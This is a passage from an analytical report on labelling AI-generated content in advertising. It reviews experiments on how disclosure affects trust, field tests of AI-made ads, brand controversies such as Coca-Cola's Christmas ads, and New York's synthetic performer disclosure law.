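People may also react differently to a label when they expect a mixture of AI and human work. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with identical, human-written Airbnb profiles. Attributing them to AI lowered trust only when readers believed that AI had written some of the profiles and people had written others. An experiment that shows each person a single ad may therefore underestimate the effect of a label in a feed where most ads have none.

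### Thirteen experiments on trust

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who didn't. According to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), the experiments had over 5,000 participants, and investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' ads disclosed AI use. Students also trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI had helped with grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed using AI.

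Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to lower perceived legitimacy, meaning that people see the conduct as less proper or acceptable. A follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, found more specifically that disclosure lowered trust by making the conduct seem less typical, less committed and less authentic.

Disclosing the use of AI lowered trust even among people with a favourable view of technology, though the drop was smaller for them. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, which suggests that people won't excuse an advertiser just because the law required the label. It also fell when the wording was gentler, for example when people said that AI had only proofread their work or that a human had reviewed the output.

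Disclosure also lowered trust whether or not people already knew about the AI. This is the best evidence here on whether candour earns trust. If admitting the use of AI earned much trust, disclosure should have raised trust among people who already knew.

Most of these situations aren't advertisements, though. Students may feel that a professor owes them her own judgement, while few viewers think an advertiser owes them a handmade commercial. The result for investors is the closest to advertising, but someone choosing where to put their savings has more reason to be wary than someone choosing a shampoo.

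A label doesn't always do harm. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot that tried to win support for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without an AI label and by 13.1 points with one, although 97.8% of the people who saw the label remembered it. The 90% confidence interval makes it unlikely that the label reduced the gain by more than about 2 points, or a sixth of the chatbot's effect. The label may have made little difference because people already expect a chatbot to be AI. Schilke and Reimann's results don't fit this explanation well, since they found a penalty even when people knew about the AI. However, their participants were judging someone's conduct, whereas the chatbot's users were responding to arguments.

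### Labels on advertisements

MediaCat's *AI disclosure* summarises a June 2026 paper by Ripinka Koli Patil and Dan Hamilton Rice, based on eight studies that included data from Meta. AI labels made people see the ads as low-effort and assume the products were low-quality, and engagement fell. The effect was stronger for handmade products and weaker when the ad emphasised the efficiency of machines.

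A label may also weaken viewers' attachment to the person in an ad. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2025) analysed engagement on TikTok after it introduced AI disclosures, and ran six preregistered experiments. Disclosure reduced engagement, mainly by weakening the one-sided bond that viewers form with a creator. Viewers thought the creator had made less effort, and signs of greater effort made the drop in engagement smaller. This is more relevant to influencers than to anonymous magazine models, with whom few readers have a bond. The body-positivity experiments suggested that the effect of labelling models may depend more on whom they are supposed to represent.

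Unlike some other experiments, *Made with… AI?* found no direct effect of disclosure on attitudes to the ad. In its sample of 269 Swedish university students, disclosure changed attitudes only indirectly, through the credibility of the source. With roughly 135 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of less than a third of a standard deviation, so it is weak evidence that labels are harmless.

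A label's wording can change the size of the penalty. MediaCat also describes a small pilot study at Linnaeus University, in which researchers interviewed people aged 18 to 30 about video ads. The interviewees trusted ads "created with AI assistance and human supervision" more than "fully AI-generated" ones, which they found cheap and lazy. This is compatible with the Arizona experiments, where gentler wording failed, because a soft label can do less harm than a blunt one but still more than no label.

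A vague label may be worse than an accurate one. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites research by Altay and Gilardi that linked scepticism about AI-labelled headlines to the assumption that AI had done all the work. Viewers who see "Made with AI" on an ad with real actors and one AI-made background may likewise assume that the actors are artificial. Le, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Saying “It's AI”*, found that people liked an ad more when they thought it explained AI's role clearly, because they found the account of how the ad was made more credible. But this finding compares clearer disclosures with less clear ones, so an ad with even the clearest disclosure might be less popular than an ad with none.

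Adding detail to a label can also reduce trust. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment on news articles in which detailed disclosures covered AI use, human oversight and accountability. Participants preferred the detailed disclosures and checked sources more often when they saw them, but they also reported less trust and subscribed less.

The largest losses were on Kickstarter, where people pledge money to creative projects. In August 2023 it began requiring creators to disclose how they used AI. *How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) estimates that the rule cut the money raised by AI projects by 39.8% and the number of backers by 23.9%, which implies about 21% less money per backer. The losses were smaller when disclosures were detailed and sounded authentic, and larger when they were very upbeat.

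The 39.8% figure may be too high. Wang and Liang used keyword searches to identify AI projects before and after the rule. The searches could have missed creators who used AI without mentioning it before August 2023, but would have found those who complied with the rule afterwards. If creators who hadn't mentioned AI tended to have weaker projects, counting such projects after the rule would have lowered the average for AI projects even if no backer minded the disclosure.

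### Admitting AI use, hiding it and being found out

*AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025) reports a July 2025 experiment that compared true and false claims about using AI. The participants, 401 US adults, imagined buying health insurance from a fictitious company that said it did or did not use AI. In the scenario, they fell ill a few months later, received less cover than they expected and learned whether AI had calculated the amount. They then rated the company on seven-point scales.

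| The company's claim | Truth | Attitude to company | Intention to renew | Feeling of betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't use AI | Doesn't use AI | 3.39 | 3.06 | 4.37 |
| Uses AI | Uses AI | 2.49 | 2.04 | 5.06 |
| Uses AI | Doesn't use AI | 2.44 | 2.22 | 5.20 |
| Doesn't use AI | Uses AI | 2.12 | 1.95 | 5.51 |

False boasting made no significant difference compared with honestly admitting AI use. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla emphasise the 1.27-point gap in attitude between false denial and true denial. But a company that uses AI can't truthfully deny it, so the relevant comparison is between admitting it (2.49) and being caught denying it (2.12), a gap of only 0.37 points. The other 0.90 points are the difference between admitting AI use and truthfully denying it.

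The 0.37-point gap has a margin of error of about 0.35 points, so it is only just distinguishable from zero. The gap in intention to renew is 0.09 points and could easily be due to chance. The experiment gives strong evidence that respondents disliked the insurer's use of AI, but much weaker evidence that they also punished the insurer for lying.

No group in the experiment met a company that lied and got away with it. Customers of such a company would believe the same thing as customers of one that truthfully denied using AI, so 3.39 is a reasonable estimate of their attitude. If *p* is the chance of exposure, the average attitude to a company that hides its AI use would be 3.39 − 1.27*p*. This equals the 2.49 for an honest admission when

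*p* = 0.90 / 1.27 ≈ 0.71.

On these figures, hiding AI use would be better for the company's reputation unless the chance of exposure were above 71%. If exposure did twice as much damage, the threshold would fall to 35%.

An advertiser shouldn't take either percentage literally. AI that decides how much a sick person receives is more serious than AI that draws a model, and the customers in the experiment found out privately. A newspaper story about a fake customer could reach people who never saw the ad and make them doubt the company's other ads. Most advertisers who hide AI use stay silent rather than deny it, and viewers may find silence easier to forgive. The calculation leaves out legal penalties and the harm to viewers who remain deceived.

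An advertiser might still be tempted to hide AI use, because admitting it hurts the advertiser immediately and hiding it does no harm until somebody finds out. Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell more when a third party exposed AI use than when the user disclosed it, but that difference matters only to advertisers who think they are likely to be exposed.

### The 73% who wouldn't be put off

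IAB draws a more encouraging conclusion from its survey with Sonata Insights, in which 73% of Gen Z and millennials said clear disclosure would either make them more likely to buy or make no difference. IAB Hong Kong's *IAB Releases Industry's First AI Transparency and Disclosure Framework* describes this result as "making transparency a trust builder, not a deterrent".

In Agile Brand Guide's breakdown, 36% said they would be more likely to buy and 37% said it would make no difference. The remaining 27% presumably said they would be less likely to buy or weren't sure. If they all said less likely, IAB could just as accurately have reported that 64% would be less likely to buy or unaffected.

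Combining the people who are more likely to buy with those who are unaffected can make an unfavourable result look good. In the CivicScience poll, 10% said AI in a brand's ads would make them more likely to buy, 36% said less likely and 54% were indifferent. By IAB's method, 64% would be more likely to buy or unaffected, although more than three times as many people were put off as were attracted.

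IAB's respondents were more positive than that. Even if all of the remaining 27% would be less likely to buy, the 36% who would be more likely to buy still lead by 9 points. The margin of error on that lead would be about 7 points for a random sample of 505. But it isn't clear what respondents were comparing. Agile Brand Guide describes the 36% as more likely to buy "if they know an ad was created with AI", while IAB's release refers to "clear disclosure". Someone could prefer a labelled AI ad to an unlabelled one and still prefer an ad with human actors to both.

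People are also poor judges of how a label would affect them, and hardly anyone would tell a pollster that honesty puts them off. The same-ad experiments don't depend on people admitting this, because they measure how people rate the ad, and the group shown the label gives lower ratings. Where the survey and the experiments disagree, the experiments are better evidence of what a label does.

### IAB's case for labelling only some ads

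In its January 2026 framework, since replaced, IAB recommended labels only where AI could mislead a reasonable consumer about authenticity, identity or representation, a test it called "materiality". The framework was voluntary and made advertisers responsible for deciding when a label was needed. It treated artificial people and voices as follows:

| Person or voice in the ad | Label recommended? |
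|---|---|
| Realistic invented person in a main role | Yes |
| Invented people in a crowd | No |
| Obvious cartoon | No |
| Consenting celebrity's replica endorsing a product | No |
| Living person's replica at an event that never happened | Yes, even with consent |
| Dead person's replica or cloned voice saying new words | Yes, even with the estate's permission |
| Generic AI narrator | No |

IAB recommended labelling an invented person "AI-generated person", with the label visible from the first frame for as long as the person is on screen. It also wanted advertisers to embed a record in the file stating whether the ad met the threshold for a label and whether it had one. Platforms and auditors could check this record even when viewers saw no label.

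IAB sensibly distinguishes endorsements from invented facts. A racing driver's authorised voice clone could recommend a car without a label, but would need one to claim he had set a track record in it when he hadn't. By the same reasoning, the skincare model's replica could say "Now in a larger jar" unlabelled, but not "My skin felt softer within a week" if she had never used the cream. The claim about her skin would still be false with a label, and IAB says disclosure doesn't excuse deceptive advertising.

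Other parts of the framework fit the materiality test less well. IAB says the effect on consumers matters, not the amount of AI, yet it asks for a label on any realistic image generated from a prompt, which would include an empty beach behind a slogan. A video of a consenting celebrity's replica, generated from a prompt, seems to need a label under the rule for video but not under the rule for replicas.

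IAB argues against labelling everything because broad rules raise costs and disrupt work without telling consumers much, and because viewers may develop "label fatigue" and stop noticing labels. The worry about fatigue is reasonable, since AI now plays some part in most large advertisers' creative work. If the same label appeared on a colour-corrected photograph and an invented customer, viewers would have little reason to pay attention to it.

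IAB also warns of the "implied-truth effect", in which people find unlabelled content more credible because other content has a label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* reports that this effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy. But the effect is a stronger argument against labelling only some uses of AI than against labelling every use. If every use had a label, viewers could correctly infer that an unlabelled ad contained no AI. Under IAB's approach, an unlabelled ad might show a celebrity's replica in front of an AI-made crowd.

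If nearly all ads had a label, it might hurt each advertiser less. In the Airbnb experiment, people distrusted AI-written profiles only when they thought other profiles were written by humans. But viewers might also stop reading a label they saw on nearly every ad.

### What the public wants and what advertisers do

Most Americans want AI labels on more ads than the IAB recommends. CivicScience found that 60% think ads that use AI should always have a label, 21% want one only if AI played a significant role, and 19% say ads should never need one.

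Young consumers want some uses of AI disclosed more than others. According to PPC Land's *IAB introduces disclosure framework as Gen Z trust in AI ads plummets*, more than half want brands to disclose fully AI-generated ads and AI images or video, but slightly less than half want disclosure of AI voices or avatars. A far larger share of Britons, 94%, told YouGov that companies should disclose AI-generated actors. YouGov asked specifically about actors, while IAB asked about a range of techniques, and 23% of its respondents wanted brands to disclose even stock photos.

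Advertisers disclose AI use less consistently than most of the public would like. Among the 190 AI users in the Advertiser Perceptions survey, 33% said they always disclose AI in their creative work, 53% sometimes do, and 11% never do. Similarly, 89% in IAB's survey disclose it at least sometimes, but less than half always do. These figures are self-reported and count advertisers, not ads, so "sometimes" could include an advertiser that labels one ad in fifty.

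Some disclosures may never reach viewers. Of the advertisers who disclose, 58% use a caption or description and 48% put a label on the screen or in the ad, but 24% use press releases or campaign documents.

Advertisers also disclose more because of rules than because of what viewers want. Among those who disclose, 61% are influenced by platform policies, 60% by the risk of misleading people and 57% by legal requirements, compared with 36% by audience expectations. Asked when disclosure matters most, 40% of all advertisers in the survey chose AI-generated people or voices, and only 17% said advertisers should disclose every time.

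In the Gallup survey, 72% of respondents want industry standards and regulations for disclosure, while 21% would leave the decision to each advertiser. This is understandable if labels lower trust, because an advertiser that labels its ads when its competitors don't would lose trust that they keep. Under a common standard, the competitors would at least have to label their ads too.

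## Whether the objection shows in clicks, sales and campaigns

Gallup asked people whether certain uses of AI are acceptable, not whether they would stop buying from a business that adopted them. A company can lose some of its audience's trust and still sell as much as before. For example, someone who thinks actors deserve the work may still buy a shampoo advertised with AI-generated people because it's on sale.

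### Between an answer and a purchase

An objection to AI-generated people can affect a purchase only if the buyer knows or suspects that the person in the ad is AI-generated. In the Ipsos and Syracuse test, at most a quarter of people who saw an AI-made ad recognised it as AI-made with any confidence.

People who notice that an ad uses AI may still not care when they choose what to buy. A survey question draws their attention to AI, whereas in a shop price, habit and taste also influence them. Digiday cites research by VML Intelligence in which only 21% of people said they would like an ad campaign less if they found out it was AI-generated. That is far below Gallup's 62%, but the two results are compatible, because a person can think businesses shouldn't use AI-generated presenters and still enjoy an ad that has one.

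Some respondents may also give the answer that sounds most considerate. Gallup's respondents answered online, with no interviewer to impress, so this is probably a smaller problem than in a telephone survey. Surveys can also miss dislike, because someone who tells a pollster that AI-generated presenters are fine may scroll past one whose smile looks wrong.

Suppose an unlabelled ad has an AI-generated presenter, and 50 of its viewers would have bought the product if the presenter had been human. If 62% of them object to such presenters and 25% recognise this one, and the two are unrelated, about 8 of the 50 object and know that the presenter is AI-generated. If a quarter of those 8 don't buy because of it, the company loses 2 sales. With a label that everybody reads, all 31 who object would know, and the company would lose about 8 sales. The quarter is an invented figure, and advertisers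 most need to know the real one.

### A choice between two phone advertisements

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested which ads people prefer when nobody has mentioned AI. In the main experiment, 800 US adults each saw a human-made ad and an AI-made ad for an invented phone, shown side by side. Each pair used one of four persuasion techniques, and 200 people saw each technique. Language models wrote the text of the AI-made ads, and the image generator Midjourney made the pictures. One of the researchers, who had no advertising training, picked the versions to use.

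Participants chose the ad they preferred and explained why. Only then did the researchers ask them which of the two was AI-generated.

| Persuasion technique | Preferred the AI-made ad | Correctly identified the AI-made ad |
|---|---|---|
| Authority (expert endorsement) | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| Consensus (popularity with other users) | 62.5% | 75.5% |
| Cognition (rational argument) | 59.5% | 64.5% |
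| Scarcity (limited availability) | 51.5% | 31.0% |
| All four | 59.1% | 58.4% |

Overall, 59.1% of participants preferred the AI-made ad, with a margin of error of about 3 points. They identified it with 58.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy varied a lot, and for the scarcity ads, 69% thought the human-made ad was the AI-made one.

People who identified the AI-made ad correctly were 21.2 points less likely to have chosen it.

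| Participant's guess | Chose the AI-made ad | Chose the human-made ad | Share choosing the AI-made ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 235 | 232 | 50.3% |
| Wrong | 238 | 95 | 71.5% |

Meguellati and colleagues call this gap a "detection penalty", which implies that recognising AI put people off. The experiment can't establish that, because the researchers didn't randomly assign what participants believed about the ads' origin. Participants also chose an ad before they were asked to guess, so they may instead have assumed that a human made the ad they liked. The counts fit both explanations equally well. Participants who chose the human-made ad identified the AI-made one 71% of the time, compared with 49.7% for those who chose the AI-made ad. Participants' comments give the second explanation some support, since older people often took polished work as a sign of human care.

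Viewers' attentiveness could also explain the gap. Someone who spots a badly drawn hand may dislike the picture for that reason and also guess correctly that AI made it.

Pooling the four techniques doesn't explain the gap. If the gap were the same size for each technique, it would have to be about 27 points to produce the overall 21.2. But comparing the techniques gives no sign of a penalty, since the AI-made ad did worst for scarcity, where people were least able to identify it. Four techniques are too few to conclude much from, particularly as people may dislike being told to hurry regardless of who made the ad.

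Meguellati and colleagues also argue that the AI-made ads won even when people recognised them, because 50.3% of those people chose the AI-made ad, while only 40.9% of all participants preferred the human-made ads. This compares two different groups. Among people who recognised the AI-made ad, 49.7% chose the human-made one, so the result was a tie. They also say that 29.4% of participants chose AI content "despite knowing its origin", but participants had not yet been asked about origin when they chose. The researchers could measure a penalty by telling a random half of participants which ad was AI-made before they choose.

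The experiment is better evidence that people can like AI-made ads when nobody mentions AI. Younger people object most in Gallup's survey, but in the experiment they preferred the AI-made ad about as often as older people did. Of the 200 participants under 35, 61% preferred it, compared with 58.5% of the 600 older ones, a difference well within the margin of error.

However, the 800 participants judged only a handful of ads, so the 59.1% is only a rough estimate for AI-made ads in general, though it is precise for the ads tested. The results don't separate ads that showed a person from ads that didn't, and participants didn't spend any money. In a smaller experiment by the same team, 400 people saw phone ads with the same picture but different slogans. When they saw the slogans together, 51.1% chose one by GPT-3.5, an older language model, and 48.9% chose one by a human.

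### Where the 0.76% and 0.65% come from

Digiday also reports that AI-made ads had an average click-through rate of 0.76%, compared with 0.65% for human-made ones, which would mean 17% more clicks. The figures come from the study of AI-made images by Netzer and three co-authors, who worked with Taboola, a company that places ads on news sites such as MSN and USA Today. In July 2023 Taboola gave advertisers a free tool for generating images and captions, and the researchers analysed ads that ran between June and August that year. None of the ads included a disclosure about AI.

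The simple averages are a poor comparison because advertisers chose when to use the tool. Suppose one advertiser gets a 1% click-through rate with either kind of image, and another gets 0.5% with either. If the first shows AI-made images 3 million times and human-made ones 1 million times, and the second does the reverse, the average rates are 0.88% for AI-made images and 0.63% for human-made ones. The averages differ even though the kind of image made no difference for either advertiser.

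To avoid this problem, Netzer and co-authors compared "sibling" ads. Advertisers often try several pictures in one campaign, so the researchers looked for sets of ads that included both AI-made and human-made images. All the ads in a set had to come from the same campaign, promote the same product, link to the same page and date from the same day. When an advertiser stopped one ad in a set, the researchers ignored later data for the rest, since advertisers tend to keep successful ads running. This left 1,186 sets, containing 4,633 ads from 202 advertisers.

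The 0.76% and 0.65% figures come from this smaller group of ads but pool all the sets together. When the researchers compared ads only within each set, the advantage disappeared. AI-made images got about 7% fewer clicks, or 4% fewer after adjustments for features such as colour and wording. Neither difference was statistically significant. The adjusted estimate is compatible with anything from about 13% fewer clicks to 6% more, so the study found no clear difference.

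The comparison still isn't a true experiment, because Taboola's software determined who saw each ad. Within the sets, it showed AI-made images about 27% less often per day, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. If it also showed them to different kinds of people, that could have raised or lowered their click-through rates.

### Images that look artificial, and images with faces

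Netzer and co-authors also asked five online raters to judge whether each of 1,751 images looked AI-generated. The raters thought 47% of AI-made images were likely or definitely human-made, and suspected AI in 25% of human-made ones. Average click-through rates differed by how the images looked as well as by how they were made.

| Image | Didn't clearly look AI-made | Looked AI-made |
|---|---|---|
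| AI-made | 0.79% | 0.62% |
| Human-made | 0.67% | 0.55% |

These are simple averages again, but the comparison within sets gave a similar pattern. Among images that raters thought were definitely human-made, the AI-made ones got about 33% more clicks. Among images that looked definitely AI-made, the AI-made ones got about 21% fewer. The difference disappeared slightly above the middle of the scale, close to the average rating for AI-made images.

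This is the best evidence from real advertising that looking artificial reduces an ad's clicks, but it doesn't prove that viewers were rejecting AI. Human-made images that looked AI-made also did worse than other human-made images, so viewers may just dislike garish or implausible pictures. The researchers adjusted for many visual features, but they couldn't account for everything that makes a picture unappealing.

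Raters were less likely to suspect AI when an image contained a face, which fits research in which people often mistook artificial faces for real ones. In a 2026 presentation, Netzer advised advertisers to consider images with more facial area. An advertiser who followed this advice with AI-made images would be making the AI harder to notice by showing AI-generated people, the use of AI that most Americans reject.

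The study doesn't report whether AI-made images with faces got more or fewer clicks than those without, so it can't show whether Gallup's 62% act on their objection. The images also came from a 2023 generator, and the researchers found that pictures from a 2024 model looked less artificial. Advertisers using current software can presumably disguise AI more easily than those in the study could.

For campaigns aimed at purchases, the researchers also checked how often a click led to one. They estimated that this rate was 18% higher for AI-made images, but the uncertainty range ran from about 5% lower to 46% higher, so a modest loss and a large gain are both possible.

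### Other field tests

NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* summarises newer research in which ads generated entirely by AI had click-through rates up to 19% higher than ads by human experts. Using AI to modify the experts' ads brought no significant improvement. The researchers think the existing designs limited what the AI could do.

In the same research, disclosure cut clicks by 31.5%. The published summaries differ on whether the comparison was with unlabelled AI-made ads or with human-made ads. If the 19% and the 31.5% apply to the same ads, the labelled ads did worse than human-made ads either way, by about 18% in the first case and 31.5% in the second. We would expect an advantage while viewers are unaware of the AI, then a loss once they are told, if the objection affects behaviour only when people know.

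The field test may have been too small for its figure of "up to" 19% to be reliable. Dataiads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025* (2025), a blog post by a company that sells AI advertising software, reports that the test covered 105,999 ad impressions (times an ad was shown). At the average click-through rate in the Taboola data, 0.71%, that would produce about 750 clicks. With 250 clicks for each of three kinds of ad, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 15%. The actual number of clicks may have been higher.

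The largest advantage for AI comes from a live Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) reports an average click-through rate of 0.98% for the AI-made ads and 0.65% for a professional designer's. The AI-made ads came from a system that researchers Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura built to predict which pictures would perform well and suit the brand. The system improved its predictions by testing pictures on real audiences. Another AI system, which aimed only for attractive pictures, reached 0.78%. Much of the advantage therefore seems to have come from choosing well among many candidates, which might also improve a human designer's results.

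Eighteen months later, the AI-made ads were still slightly ahead of the company's new human-designed campaign, at 3.38% to 3.24%. This makes it less likely that novelty explained the original result. But the comparison has little bearing on AI-generated people, because the AI produced backgrounds that promoted exploring nature, and few people object to AI-generated scenery.

Novelty is a bigger concern for personalised AI video ads. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes research on these ads by Kumar and Kapoor, who caution that people may have clicked because a personalised video was unusual. If so, the effect could fade as such ads become common.

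Sales data are much rarer than click data. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments at an online retailer, including one in which AI wrote the titles of its Google Shopping ads. Sales, the share of visitors who bought something and the value of their baskets all fell slightly, but none of the changes was statistically significant. The researchers attribute the lack of a significant effect on sales to using an AI model that they hadn't adapted to online retail. Since the AI wrote only text, the result provides little evidence about AI-generated presenters.

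One reason for the shortage is that sales effects are hard to detect. Suppose 1% of people who see an ad buy the product, and using an AI-generated presenter would reduce that by a twentieth, to 0.95%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the loss, a company would need to show each version to about

16 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.0005² ≈ 630,000

people. It would also need to assign them at random and keep track of what they bought. A large online retailer could do this, but a company that sells drinks through supermarkets would find it very difficult. A loss of a twentieth would still matter to either of them.

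Clicks and sales may also lead to different conclusions. The Ipsos and Syracuse researchers found that AI-made ads did worse than human-made ones even when viewers couldn't tell them apart. An expensive television campaign usually has to make people remember the brand, but a picture can attract a click without doing that.

### Coca-Cola's Christmas advertisements

Coca-Cola ran AI-made Christmas ads for two years. In November 2024 it released three, modelled on its 1995 commercial "The Holidays Are Coming", according to Forrester's *Coca-Cola’s AI-Generated Holiday Ads Approach A Creative Tipping Point*. The ads included AI-generated people. Creative workers complained of an "AI sheen" and a lack of realism. Marketing-Interactive describes a more mixed reception, in which some viewers praised the technical execution and others called the result "soulless".

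In Coca-Cola's 2025 Christmas ad, the company's trucks drove through snow into a town while wild animals looked on (West Virginia University, 2025). The only human character was Santa, who stepped out of one of the trucks at the end (VnExpress, *Coca-Cola slammed again for ‘soulless’ AI-generated Christmas ad*, 2025). Coca-Cola defended the campaign as "another proof point in our journey of using emerging technology".

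Replacing the people with animals didn't stop the criticism. eWeek's *Coca-Cola Gets Into AI-Generated Spirit With Holiday Ads* reported about 2,300 comments under the ad on YouTube, many of them hostile. Commenters objected to the loss of jobs and asked why there was a sloth in the snow. In some frames the trucks had extra wheels. People evidently objected to more than AI-generated people, which fits Gallup's finding that up to 47% of adults don't accept AI-made final content of any kind.

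Coca-Cola's 2026 holiday film, "Enjoy Joy", shows friends and family at seasonal gatherings. Reason Why's *Coca-Cola renuncia a la IA en su anuncio de Navidad* (2026) reports that the company made it without AI after the public's lukewarm response to the earlier ads. Kelly's *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign* (2026) also links the change to the backlash. This is a reasonable inference, but the company's own announcement, *It’s Beginning to Look a Lot Like Coca‑Cola* (2026), doesn't mention AI or give any reason for the change.

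The company has not given up on AI elsewhere either. Only weeks earlier, its Fanta brand ran an AI-made Halloween ad, which got a scathing review in *Fanta's AI slop Halloween advert is a real horror show* (Foley, 2026). If Coca-Cola had evidence that AI-made ads were losing it a lot of sales, it would be odd to use one for Fanta. Managers may have decided that the risk was worth taking for Halloween but not for Christmas, when Coca-Cola's brand relies heavily on nostalgia.

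Comparing Coca-Cola's Christmas sales in 2025 and 2026 wouldn't show whether the objection affected sales, because the company changed the story and the cast along with the production method, and sales also depend on prices, promotions and shelf space. A useful test would be to make two versions of the same script, one with AI and one without, and show each to randomly chosen households or regions.

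### McDonald's and Guess

McDonald's withdrew an AI-made Christmas ad in the Netherlands after a backlash in December 2025. The ad showed AI-generated people having a miserable Christmas and suggested sheltering in McDonald's until January. Viewers may have disliked the gloomy joke as well as the artificial people, so a human-made version might also have annoyed them.

The withdrawal shows that McDonald's thought the ad was no longer worth running. It doesn't show that sales fell, and the company removed the ad too quickly to find out. The decision may still have been sensible, because the ad could bring in only limited extra business, while the bad publicity could have continued for weeks.

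The Guess ad in *Vogue*, which worried some human models, is a clearer example of an objection to AI-generated people, because it showed little besides an invented model. But one magazine ad is a tiny part of a clothing brand's marketing, so nobody could detect its effect in company sales. Guess could have learned more by printing the AI-generated model in half the copies and a human model in the same clothes in the other half, each with a different discount code.

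### Brands that promise not to use AI

Some companies hope to benefit from the objection. Digiday reports that the clothing brand Aerie and the soap brand Dove have promised not to use AI in their ads. Others distance themselves from AI less directly, such as He Gets Us, a Christian campaign that shot its 2026 Super Bowl commercial on film with real people, and Porsche, which commissioned a hand-drawn holiday ad. Digiday also cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that by 2027, 20% of brands will use the absence of AI to set themselves apart.

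The exact terms of a company's promise matter. Forrester lists Dove among the advertisers with AI-made commercials, which seems to contradict Digiday's account. Both could be right if Dove's promise covers only how it portrays women, which would leave it free to use AI for other things. Justin Booth-Clibborn of the production company Passion warns in Digiday that an anti-AI position is "very dangerous" for a brand because AI is already used almost everywhere, including at his own company. A reporter might discover, for example, that an agency had used a chatbot to draft the script.

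A narrower promise, such as "No AI-generated people in our ads," would be easier to keep, and the company could check every finished ad against it. It would also address the use that 62% of adults in Gallup's survey reject. A brand gains little by promising not to use chatbots in planning, since three-quarters of adults accept AI for drafting.

No one knows whether such promises increase sales. Even if Aerie's sales rose after its promise, the cause might be new products or a good season. Brands also choose whether to make the promise, and those whose customers care most about real bodies have the most to gain. Success at Aerie would therefore be weak evidence that the same promise would help a bank or a tyre manufacturer.

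### Online anger as evidence about sales

Advertisers and journalists often judge these campaigns by the reaction online, but the people who comment are a small and unusual part of the audience. If 10 million people had seen Coca-Cola's 2025 ad and 2,300 of them had commented, that would be about one viewer in 4,300. The other viewers might have agreed with the commenters, enjoyed the ad or forgotten it, and the comments don't show which.

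People with a professional interest are likely to be overrepresented among those who complain. Forrester attributes the controversy over the 2024 ads to creators, who had reason to fear for their jobs. Their complaints may be justified, but illustrators and film-makers are a tiny share of the people who buy cola. Some people who shared the ads to mock them may not have been customers.

Posting a comment is also easier than giving up a favourite drink. A YouTube commenter joked that the ad was the most profitable commercial in Pepsi's history. Testing that would require finding out whether people who disliked the ad later bought more Pepsi than similar people who hadn't seen it.

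Anger could help sales in the short term by reminding people that the product exists. It could also do harm that a test of clicks would miss, such as gradually leading viewers to see the brand as low-quality. The Taboola study covered just over ten weeks, and the ads came from many advertisers that readers may never have heard of. A famous brand has more goodwill to lose, and might lose it too slowly to notice in a single Christmas season.

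## What the law requires of advertisers

New York usually requires advertisers to disclose when they knowingly use an AI-generated person in a visual ad. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the requirement on 11 December 2025, and it took effect on 9 June 2026, according to Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026). It was the first such state law in the US. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) adds the requirement to General Business Law § 396-b, a 1965 provision aimed at dealers who advertise goods without disclosing that they are dealers.

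### Who has to disclose in New York

The duty applies to anyone "engaged in the business of dealing in any property or service" who produces or creates an ad for that property or service. This clearly includes the skincare company if the company makes its own ad. If an agency makes it, the company could argue that it didn't produce the ad, and the agency could argue that it deals in advertising, not skin cream. The older part of § 396-b counts agents as persons, so the duty probably covers the agency, but a court would have to decide whether that definition applies to the new duty. Newspapers, television stations, streaming services and billboard owners have no duty under the law, even if they run an unlabelled ad.

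The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) reads the law as covering any ad distributed to New York audiences, wherever the advertiser is based. On that reading, a national advertiser must either label the ad everywhere or make a separate version for New York.

To break the law, an advertiser must also have "actual knowledge" that a synthetic performer is in the ad. If a freelance editor adds an AI-generated customer to a café's ad without telling the café, the café hasn't broken the law. This rule protects honest companies, but it also gives careless ones a reason not to ask their suppliers whether they used synthetic performers.

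### The definition of a synthetic performer

The definition is a single long sentence with five elements:

1. There is a digital asset that someone created, reproduced or modified by computer.
2. They did so with generative AI or "a software algorithm".
3. They intended the asset to give a particular impression.
4. The impression is of a human performer giving a visual or audiovisual performance.
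5. That performer is not recognisable as any identifiable real performer.

The second element covers much more than AI. Conventional computer graphics also depend on software algorithms, so Lil Miquela would seem to qualify even in her original form. *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the New York State Broadcasters Association was still concerned about how broad the definition was after lawmakers had added exemptions.

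The third element depends on intention, so a presenter with distorted fingers still needs a label if the advertiser meant her to look human. It is unclear under the fifth element who must be able to recognise the performer. Friends and agents would recognise the replicas of H&M's models, but most shoppers might not. If the test is whether an ordinary shopper would recognise the model, a replica of a little-known model could count as a synthetic performer.

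### Exemptions, penalties and gaps

Audio ads are exempt, as are ads that use AI only to translate a human performer's words into another language. Loeb & Loeb's *Will There Be a New York Law Requiring Disclosure of AI Use* (2025) describes the audio exemption as a last-minute amendment. Ads for films, television programmes, video games and similar works are also exempt if their use of a synthetic performer is consistent with its use in the work. A game's trailer can therefore show the game's own characters without a label.

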